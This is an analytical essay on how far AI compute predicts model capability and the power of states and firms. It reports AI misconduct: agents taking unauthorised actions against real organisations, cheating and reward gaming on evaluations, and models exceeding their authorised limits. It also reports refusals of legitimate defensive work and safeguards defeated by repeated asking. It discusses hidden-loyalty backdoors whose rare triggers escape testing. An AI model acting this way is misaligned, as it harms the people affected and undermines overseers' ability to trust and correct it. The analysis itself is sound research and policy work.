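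The change from no successes to complete success makes the difference between Sol and Astra look enormous. Other tests of the same two models give a more moderate picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that develops cyber tests for AI models, reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
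| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

The two models look identical on the elite challenges, but Astra succeeds a little more than twice as often on the hard ones. A test can show no difference, a moderate one or a total one, depending on how its difficulty compares with the models' ability. If an analyst knew how much training compute each model used, they could make the effect of compute look large or small by choosing a different test.

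AISI's results on Zero Energy also have weaknesses. A configuration error gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. An important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. On the other hand, AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. It has also found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, according to its summary of work published in July 2026. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret until evaluators have checked how the model reached its answer.

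Developers set their own thresholds by what a model can do rather than by how much compute it took. OpenAI's "Critical" level in cyber security can be reached in two ways. A model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level lower, and in September 2026 treated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Zero Energy resembles the second route to Critical, although it is a single small network.

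Such a threshold leaves room for judgement, for example about what counts as "many" systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that firms also consider how much a model helps defenders. Two developers could therefore reach different decisions about equally capable models, and a change in a model's official level does not measure how much its capability changed.

### Biology: knowledge and laboratory work

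The simplest biology tests are now far too easy for leading models. AISI reports that people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and that leading models now score well above the biology experts. But it warns that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in the laboratory as a PhD researcher, so it separately tests how well models write procedures and troubleshoot experiments.

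The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in which Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% (about four of 77) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five of 76) of those who had only the internet. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

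Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval runs from AI making success about a fifth as likely to almost three times as likely. The researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%. The result is good evidence that AI did not make most novices capable of this work, but weak evidence that it made no difference.

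The trial also used models from mid-2025 and tested only novices. A trained biologist might gain more from a model because they can recognise a good suggestion and carry it out, or less because they already know most of the information it provides. ECI scores have risen since then, but no one has shown how an increase in ECI affects success in the laboratory. If novices are limited by their hands-on skill, even a large increase could have little effect on their results. Without comparable trials of several models, researchers can't calculate a relationship between compute and a model's ability to help with laboratory work.

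Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, while CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that have even more destructive potential. Anthropic has applied safeguards on the assumption that its leading models may have reached CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

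This finding doesn't contradict the trial, because well-resourced attackers already have much of the equipment and skill that novices lack. The same model can help a novice little and a professional team considerably, so a single "biological capability" score would hide the difference that matters most. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and outsiders would need access to the model without safeguards to check that judgement.

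### Biological models with little compute

General-purpose models are only part of the biological risk. Specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text and need far less compute to train. The cluster of 20,000 H100s would need less than five hours to do all the arithmetic used to train AlphaFold 2.

The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, so that the government would hear about models that the general threshold would miss. The government could not tell from compute alone which of these models were dangerous, because most have ordinary scientific uses and the danger depends heavily on the training data.

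AISI studied this last point in October 2026 in protein models whose developers remove risky material from the training data. Its summary calls the method effective and selective, but says its effect may not last after fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on new data. Two protein models with the same training compute can therefore differ in risk, and a small amount of additional training may remove the difference.

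AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers restrict who can use such tools, but if an agent can reconstruct one from a scientific paper, it is impossible to tell who has a working copy from the restrictions or the compute recorded for the original. Adding up a developer's compute can also mislead because a general model that can find and operate a good biological tool may be more useful to a biologist than one with ten times the training compute and no such tool.

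### How safeguards separate capability from use

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model released with different levels of safeguards, and Fable's are stricter. Both have the same training compute, but Mythos may answer a request that Fable refuses. Compute can at best predict what the underlying model can do. The help a particular person can get from it also depends on which version they can use and how well its safeguards work.

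OpenAI's figures show how large this effect can be. In its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%, so Astra lets through 8.5% and Sol 41%. Multiplying these shares by the models' success rates on Irregular's hard challenges gives 3.3% for Astra and 7.0% for Sol. On this rough calculation, Astra would be less useful than Sol to someone trying to misuse it, even though Astra is the more capable model.

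The calculation treats each request as a single attempt. If a user could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one got past Astra's safeguards would be 59%. In practice, the developer of a closed model can notice repeated attempts and block the account, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do so because Claude runs on systems Anthropic oversees.

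With open-weight models, the developer has no such control. AISI got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking a few more times. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Users can also often train away an open model's refusals.

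Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data and training exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, while a similar version trained without this filtering scored 90.5%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still outperformed its predecessor. No one outside the company has verified the result.

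Safeguards can also stop legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack because the work resembled hacking. The staff used open-weight models instead, which were weaker but for a short time had more usable capability than the best models.

An analyst therefore has to decide whose capability they are judging. AISI and CAISI disable the safeguards of closed models for their main cyber tests, so their results describe what the developer's staff or someone who stole the model could do, but not what an ordinary customer could do. A test of the public version with its safeguards on is better evidence of what customers could do. For an open-weight model, it is prudent to assume that a determined user can remove the safeguards.

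### What a model does not supply

Even a model without safeguards provides only part of what an attack requires. To carry out a biological attack, someone still has to want to cause harm, obtain the materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and find a way to deliver the weapon. Better advice can reduce the skill needed for some of these steps, but it cannot replace the materials.

A cyber attack needs far less physical equipment than a biological one, so models that score highly may be used to cause harm sooner. But on The Last Ones, AISI gives the models network access at the start, which a real attacker would have to gain. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker,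 who might supply what they lack.

Cyber attacks also depend less on human intent than they seem to. During a routine evaluation in 2026, AISI's test agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Biological weapons still require people to do the physical work, and states are much more likely than individuals to have the staff and facilities for it.

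## Judging a country's power from its compute

Political scientists were measuring national power long before anyone used AI chips to do so. Their best-known index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which Singer, Bremer and Stuckey published in 1972. It averages a state's share of the world total in each of six resources: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For 2012 it puts China at about 22% and the United States at about 14%.

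Suppose an analyst added compute as a seventh resource, using the national shares of 72% and 10% from the customs count:

United States: (6 × 14% + 72%) / 7 ≈ 22%

China: (6 × 22% + 10%) / 7 ≈ 20%

The two countries change places, and compute accounts for almost half of the American score. The calculation is only an illustration because it combines data from different years. Newer figures would not solve the main problem, which is that nobody has shown that compute deserves the same weight as steel or soldiers. The weight matters because a resource that one country dominates strongly affects an average of shares.

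### Costs and the spread of technology

In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) objects that gross totals leave out what a country must spend to feed, police and defend its own people. A large, poor country can have a high total but little left to use against other countries. Britain won the Opium War that began in 1839, although China's economy was far larger than Britain's at the time.

As a rough correction, Beckley multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person. A country of a billion people who each produce $1,000 a year has twice the GDP of a country of 50 million who each produce $10,000, but on Beckley's measure the smaller country is five times as powerful. He found that this measure matched the outcomes of past wars and disputes better than GDP or CINC did.

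A government couldn't readily use all of its country's compute, and GDP per person would be a poor way to estimate how much to subtract. The largest deduction is probably for the work the chips already do, because a government that took them over would have to cut off paying customers. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14.4 million H100e and China about 2 million, if the customs shares apply to the 20 million H100e sold. If the United States could redirect 10% of its chips in an emergency and China 50%, they would have 1.4 million and 1 million H100e to use. Both percentages are invented to illustrate how a sevenfold advantage in total compute could be much smaller in usable compute.

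Ding (2024), in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that a country's power depends more on how widely a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, spreads through its economy than on whether the country invented it first or dominates the industry that makes it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers, spread new machinery across more industries and became the leading economy.

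On this view, a chip count is a poor measure of a country's power because it shows where the hardware is, but not whether factories, hospitals and ministries have learned to use it. A country can also spread AI through its economy using compute rented from abroad, which a count of domestic chips leaves out.

### Who controls a data centre

To coerce another state with AI, a government needs control over the chips, good enough models to run on them, armed forces or industries that use the models, and a threat that its opponent believes. A chip count can be a misleading measure of each of these.

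Several governments can have a claim on the same data centre. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of Claude, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. The table shows what each government could do if such a site were in Malaysia and an American company owned it.

| Government | Connection to the site | What it could do |
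|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Host | Tax and inspect the site, demand data or cut off the power |
| United States | Home of the owner and the chip designer | Restrict the lease or refuse further chips |
| China | Home of the tenant | Influence how the tenant uses the finished model |
| Taiwan | Manufacturer of the chips | Withhold future chips, but not disable these ones |

Counting these chips by location, by ownership or by use therefore describes three different kinds of control.

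Some countries have very little compute when it is counted by where the data centres are. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that Europe's major known AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known site in operation. But South Korea's score of almost zero on this measure understates its influence, because it makes advanced chips that other countries need.

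The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that hosting data centres is valuable even when foreigners own the equipment, because a government can more easily regulate a company that has invested heavily on its territory. But it acknowledges that the host country doesn't automatically control the models trained there. A model running in a local data centre also falls behind if its foreign developer stops updating it.

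Counting compute by ownership can overstate American power. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a project funded by Google's charitable arm, warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. They could also use American dependence on the sites as leverage in a dispute, and moving the data centres elsewhere would be slow and expensive.

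Companies may accept these risks to get electricity sooner. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre roughly $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The Emirati figure does not include delays from the 2026 war with Iran. An American company that builds abroad to save time adds to the US total when compute is counted by owner, but it also gives the host government some control over the site.

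### Which models run on the chips

American chips do not necessarily run American models. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon through its Bedrock service, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Chinese developers can also earn money from this. Moonshot AI, for example, requires companies that offer Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it.

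Bresnick argues that American infrastructure therefore helps Chinese models win users and gives China more soft power. This is a good reason not to treat the American share of compute as the share of AI use that depends on American developers. It is weaker evidence that China has coercive power. Once an American company has downloaded an open-weight model, China can't switch it off, and the US government may be able to restrict its use. American developers lose customers, but China does not gain the control it would have if those customers depended on data centres in China.

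A country that rents the best models from abroad can do more with AI today than an analyst would estimate from its domestic chips. But its supplier could restrict access during a crisis, so an analyst who judges the country by the models it uses may overestimate what it could do in a war.

### Use by armed forces and industry

Anthropic says that China's armed forces are buying Chinese AI systems, including DeepSeek models used to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases are evidence of interest, but they don't show how well the systems work. Anthropic also says that a government could deploy a new AI capability in weeks. But armed forces have to connect a model to their equipment, train people to use it and find out when it fails, which may take much longer than copying the software.

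How much compute armed forces need depends on how they use AI. A single cyber attack may take almost none, as the test results in the previous section showed, but giving every soldier an assistant takes far more. China has about two million active military personnel. Running an agent for each of them at the same time would take about 40,000 Blackwell chips, or 100,000 H100e, by the earlier estimate for agents with inputs of 25,000 tokens. That is 5% of the compute in China at the end of 2025.

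However, China has few Blackwell chips. The earlier comparisons of Blackwell with Nvidia's older H200 imply that the same work would take three to 16 times as much capacity on older chips, or roughly 16% to 80% of China's total. China's stock therefore might not seriously limit this use, or it might nearly rule it out, depending on a detail of chip design that H100e does not capture.

### Threats and targets

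A coercive threat works only if the target believes it will be harmed if it refuses and spared if it complies. AI makes it difficult to create this belief with some weapons. A government that proves it can exploit an unknown software flaw helps its opponent fix the flaw. A large data centre is easy to see, but an opponent cannot tell from it what the models inside could do.

A country can also coerce others with very little compute. Russia's nuclear weapons would deter an attack even if it had no AI chips. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. US export rules bar Iran from buying advanced AI chips, yet it could damage very expensive computing equipment with cheap weapons. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted power, and that water from the fire suppression systems caused further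 damage. Iranian state media said that Iran targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations.

Much of what makes compute easy to count also makes it easy to attack. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a report on research from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, notes that large data centres have fixed addresses and use enormous amounts of power and water. An adversary can use this information to find a country's AI capacity, estimate its size and damage it. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that very large campuses will become high-value targets and affect defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

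When compute is concentrated, the damage from one attack is hard to judge from national totals. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which about 1.12 million were probably at Colossus 2. If the world's stock had grown to about 32 million by then, the site held 3.5% of it and perhaps 5% of the American total. Losing the site would barely change a comparison between the United States and China, but SpaceX would lose about 80% of its compute. Brookings notes that stronger buildings and air defences can help protect data centres, but they are costly and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

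Future supply is also vulnerable, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. If a war stopped Taiwanese production, the United States would keep the chips it already had. Huawei, which relies on a Chinese manufacturer, is expected to make 880,000 H100e in 2026. At that rate, China would need about 14 years to close its gap of 12.4 million H100e with the United States, assuming no chips failed and the United States had no other supply. The immediate effect would be to stop most of the severalfold annual growth in compute that American developers have planned for. Judging the United States by its present stock therefore overstates its independence, but losing Taiwan's supply would not quickly put China ahead.

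### Denying chips and cloud access

Compute is a better guide to a state's power to deny AI to others. To do this, a state needs only to control something its opponent cannot easily replace, even if it lacks the best models or armed forces that use them well. According to Bresnick, American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the cloud market.

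The two forms of denial work at different speeds. A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has. If the world's stock continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, a country that held 5% of it and could add no more would hold 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. A country that rents its compute can lose access in a day, even though its own chip count stays the same.

A country's stock of compute is an imperfect measure of its power, because some countries can deny others the means to make compute. The Netherlands has few AI chips but is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. The United States also depends on China for some parts of its data centres, including, according to the Carnegie Endowment, many critical parts for the large transformers that connect them to the electricity grid. North American buyers already wait more than two years on average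 for a large transformer. An analyst judging this power should therefore look at how much of each essential component a country supplies and how long it would take to replace that supply.

The Carnegie Endowment compares countries that host AI data centres with the members of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. It argues that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could let a host do real harm to others if it could credibly take that compute offline. One weakness of the comparison is that lost compute is much easier to replace than lost oil. When the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, normal growth makes up for a 5% loss in about 20 days.

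The argument is stronger when a few firms use most of the compute. At the end of 2025, 5% of the world's chips came to about a million H100 equivalents, slightly less than Anthropic's entire estimated supply. A host that withdrew that much compute from one developer could halt most of its work, even if the world total recovered within weeks.

The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips shows how officials quantify the power to deny access to chips. It sets a licensing limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), or about 760 H100s. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100's TPP is 15,832 at its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8) and 15,824 at its 16-bit speed (989 × 16), so TPP avoids the factor-of-two error that can affect H100e.

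The limit is low compared with a frontier developer's fleet, but it still allows an efficient training run. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training DeepSeek-V3. A company with 757 H100s could complete that in about 147 days and stay within the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work, so a company might also rent from several unconnected sites.

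The BIS rule on remote access covers chips that are already installed abroad. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that data centres above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving these customers. The rule also requires a licence for using remote access to train or supply models for companies in China and the other listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that commercial recommender systems are exempt. It also reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help analysts too.

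The US government may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The department had also supported a bill that would let it regulate such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but by May the Senate had not. If a court found the rule unlawful, the US would have less power to deny compute, even though the number of chips in each country would not have changed.

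### Three measures of the gap with China

The American lead over China looks very different depending on whether an analyst measures chips, models or use:

| Measure | Size of the gap |
|---|---|
| AI compute supplied since 2022 | The United States has about 7 times as much |
| Chips made in 2026 | Nvidia makes about 26 times as much compute as Huawei |
| Capability of the best models | China was seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025 |
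| Adoption | No common unit |

The second gap is larger than the first because Nvidia also sells to other countries, and China gets chips from suppliers other than Huawei. The second gap is better evidence of the power to deny chips to another country than of what either country can run today.

The gap between models is small compared with the gap in chips because capability grows with the logarithm of compute, and because Chinese developers can rent chips and distil American models. The gap between models also reflects only the best model on each side, not how many copies each country can run. A country could be seven months behind in quality and also able to run only a seventh as many copies. The delay matters more for a task that one good model can do, but the number of copies matters more for monitoring millions of messages.

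Adoption is the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic says that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones, but cloud customers are a poor guide to use inside armed forces or state-owned factories. Adoption also affects how useful a lead in capability is. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A seven-month lead helps a country whose companies respond this quickly, because they can fix flaws before a rival has a model that finds them. If they took a year, most of that advantage would be gone.

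### The dispute over compute as strategic power

The Carnegie Endowment argues for treating compute as strategic power partly because governments can influence it. A data centre is useful as soon as it opens, whereas training experts takes years. Governments can also track chips and restrict their supply. A country with its own compute can keep military models and data under its control, tax the industry and have more say over international rules. The paper's statistics need some caution because its claim that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters comes from Epoch AI's partial sample of supercomputers.

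Anthropic argues that compute is essential to developing models, using them at home and selling them abroad, and that better algorithms cannot replace it because developers need compute to find them. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling its models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States does neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by using them more widely.

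Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because the policies it recommends would restrict its competitors. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under tighter controls. Under the earlier conversion, ten times the compute gives a lead of about eight months, so 11 times would give about nine. A 12-month lead would take about 26 times as much compute, and a 24-month lead more than 600 times. Anthropic's first scenario therefore depends on something besides the chip ratio, such as an end to distillation or AI that speeds up AI research. Either is possible, but the compute figures alone do not support a two-year lead.

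Anthropic's second scenario also contains much of the case against measuring national power by compute. If a country with fewer chips and weaker models can gain the advantage by using AI more effectively, a count of chips could identify the wrong leader. Ding makes a similar argument. China has other resources that matter. It generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, produces more PhDs in science and engineering.

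The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and whether its benefits will come from the best models or from widespread use. Compute is strong evidence of national power only if automated research gives the leader a rapidly growing advantage, and nobody yet knows whether it will. If progress is slower, organisations have time to adapt and rivals have time to copy, so skills and institutions matter more.

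### Whether a state can command private compute

National totals also count private companies' chips as if they belonged to the state. In 2026 a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic tested how far the American government could control a frontier developer.

Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. On 24 February, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct some private production for national defence. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials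 also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk.

The government carried out only the second threat, so it is still unclear whether it could have forced Anthropic to cooperate. Rozenshtein argues that this depends on what the government demands. An order to supply an existing model on different terms is a smaller demand than an order to train a new one. Lawfare also notes that presidents have barely used the act's power to allocate resources since the Korean War.

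The government had more power to exclude Anthropic than to command it. The company's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 2% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so losing it alone would have done little damage. But the designation could also have affected its suppliers. In a Lawfare discussion, Rozenshtein pointed out that Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's compute, are defence contractors. If the government had forbidden all its contractors to do business with Anthropic, the company could have lost most of its chips.

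The courts have disagreed about how far this power extends, because the department relied on two laws. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes a 27 August ruling that the designation under one law was "illegal and baseless" and punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as not requiring the company to have bad motives. The judges accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation.

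*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the court's ruling applies to Defense Department work and does not ban Anthropic from the whole federal government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case because it reversed rulings that favoured the government in three earlier cases.

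China's government can direct investment and override local opposition more easily, which may also give it more control over privately owned chips. But outsiders have little evidence of how quickly it could take compute from companies such as Alibaba or ByteDance, or at what economic cost.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not change the American chip count. Anthropic had about 7% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and analysts would have counted most of it towards American power before and after the Pentagon stopped using Claude. An army can replace one supplier without losing much when many developers make similar models. But in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on Epoch AI's index, and the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic.

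## Judging the power of the firms and groups at the frontier

Counting a firm's chips treats the firm as a single actor, but a few people inside it decide what to train, who may use a model before its release and when to stop a training run. A small group could therefore gain a great deal of power without the firm adding any chips.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group take control of a country. The group might be led by a head of state or the head of an AI company. Seizing power has always required the help of many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove this check.

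Suppose a plan needs 50 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If AI did the work of 45 of them, the chance would rise to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Real people influence one another, so the true probabilities would differ, but a plan that depends on fewer people is still easier to carry out.

A leader could openly make the AI systems in an army or ministry put the leader's orders above the law. To judge this danger, an analyst needs to know whose orders a system follows when orders conflict, whether it refuses illegal ones, and who can change how it responds. Measuring compute doesn't answer these questions, because a government could replace a lawful system with one loyal to its leader and run it on the same chips.

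Someone with access to training could also make a model secretly loyal to them while it behaved normally for everyone else, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Assessing this risk requires knowing who can change the training data or the finished model, and whether anyone independent checks the changes. A model's total training compute doesn't help, because the training needed to instill the loyalty might add very little to it.

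*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic further trained an existing model on 80 sets of tasks that models had passed, or could pass, by cheating. In simulations, the new version attacked other computer systems to get a better score, while the original did not behave nearly as badly. The experiment was about cheating, not loyalty to a person, but an outsider comparing the two versions by compute would have had no reason to expect the difference.

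Tests of the finished model might miss a hidden loyalty too. If the model acts on it only after a phrase that appears in one of every billion ordinary requests, a test with a million such requests has about a 0.1% chance of including the phrase. More generally, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the settings in which researchers obtained them. Complete training records would be better evidence.

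Davidson and colleagues also warn that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest models and use them for strategy, cyber attacks or weapons development. Compute is more informative here, because it limits how many copies of a model a group can run. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100e. If that compute came from Blackwell chips, it could run about 350,000 agents, based on the earlier estimate for inputs of 25,000 tokens. But the 90% interval for the whole fleet is more than 900,000 H100e wide, over 50 times that amount, so nobody could detect the diversion of one per cent by estimating the fleet from outside.

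The argument depends on AI systems that are much more capable and reliable than those of 2026. The group would also have to make the systems obey it, and the July 2026 agent attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer can have a capability without controlling it. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that its checks before release did not show how badly its models would behave in incidents that summer. These failures make a successful seizure of power less likely for now, but they are weak protection in the long run because developers are working hard to make their models more reliable.

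### Why equal compute can mean unequal power

Suppose two firms each have a million H100e and equally good models, but different internal rules:

| Question | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the unreleased model? | 2,000 staff, whose requests the firm logs | The chief executive and ten engineers |
| Who can alter it? | Two teams, which must both approve any change | Any of three engineers |
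| Who can stop a training run? | The chief executive, the board or the head of safety | Only the chief executive |

The two firms may be equally powerful against outsiders, but firm B's chief executive has far more personal power. Anyone in firm A who wanted to alter the model for their own purposes would need accomplices in both teams, and 2,000 colleagues would know roughly what the model could do. Hardly anyone in firm B would be able to notice that the model had been altered.

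However, restricting access is not always a bad sign. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy. This makes theft harder, but it could also concentrate control if the remaining people can act without approval. An analyst therefore needs to know the approval rules as well as the number of accounts.

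Outsiders know little about these rules at frontier developers, but the companies' accounts of past decisions provide some evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Someone at the company could evidently reverse a run and halt part of the work on training, though Anthropic doesn't say who made these decisions or who could have overruled them. The right to stop a run is also of little use if the people who have it don't believe the warnings, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors.

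### The gap between internal and public models

OpenAI has repeatedly published results from models that its customers could not yet use. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in February. An unreleased model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture during testing, and OpenAI shared the disproof in May. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results in August from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra in September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), which also mentions an unreleased research model at another developer.

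In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. The Next Web reported that many came with proofs that software can check, but that OpenAI warned the others may contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as confirmed discoveries. Outsiders learned how much the model could do only when OpenAI chose to tell them.

The August results show that an insider may need little inference compute. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens used to find the ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its earlier model Sol. At the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, $2,000 would rent a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 for just under a second. The $2,000 figure may leave out problems the model failed to solve. Even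 so, a mathematician with $2,000 and no access to Astra could not have bought the same results, so access to the model mattered much more than the amount of compute.

Unreleased models can also change how developers rank. At the earlier rate of about 13 ECI points a year, a model six months ahead of the public frontier would score about 6.5 points higher. The leading public models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were only about 3 points apart in May 2026. If only one of the four had such a model, that company would be ahead whatever its public rank.

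Some internal models never reach the public. In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. An estimate of OpenAI's power based only on released models would omit Astra, but including its full capability would overstate what the company could safely do with it.

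Outsiders have occasionally had direct access to internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the research organisation access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The assessment window lasted four weeks. This kind of assessment allows a better comparison than public scores do, but it is out of date once a firm has a new internal model.

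### Chips that a firm may not use for everything

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company also began requiring its strictest security for all work involving Astra or cyber capability. OpenAI said that a significant number of these workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, and that it would prioritize safety research.

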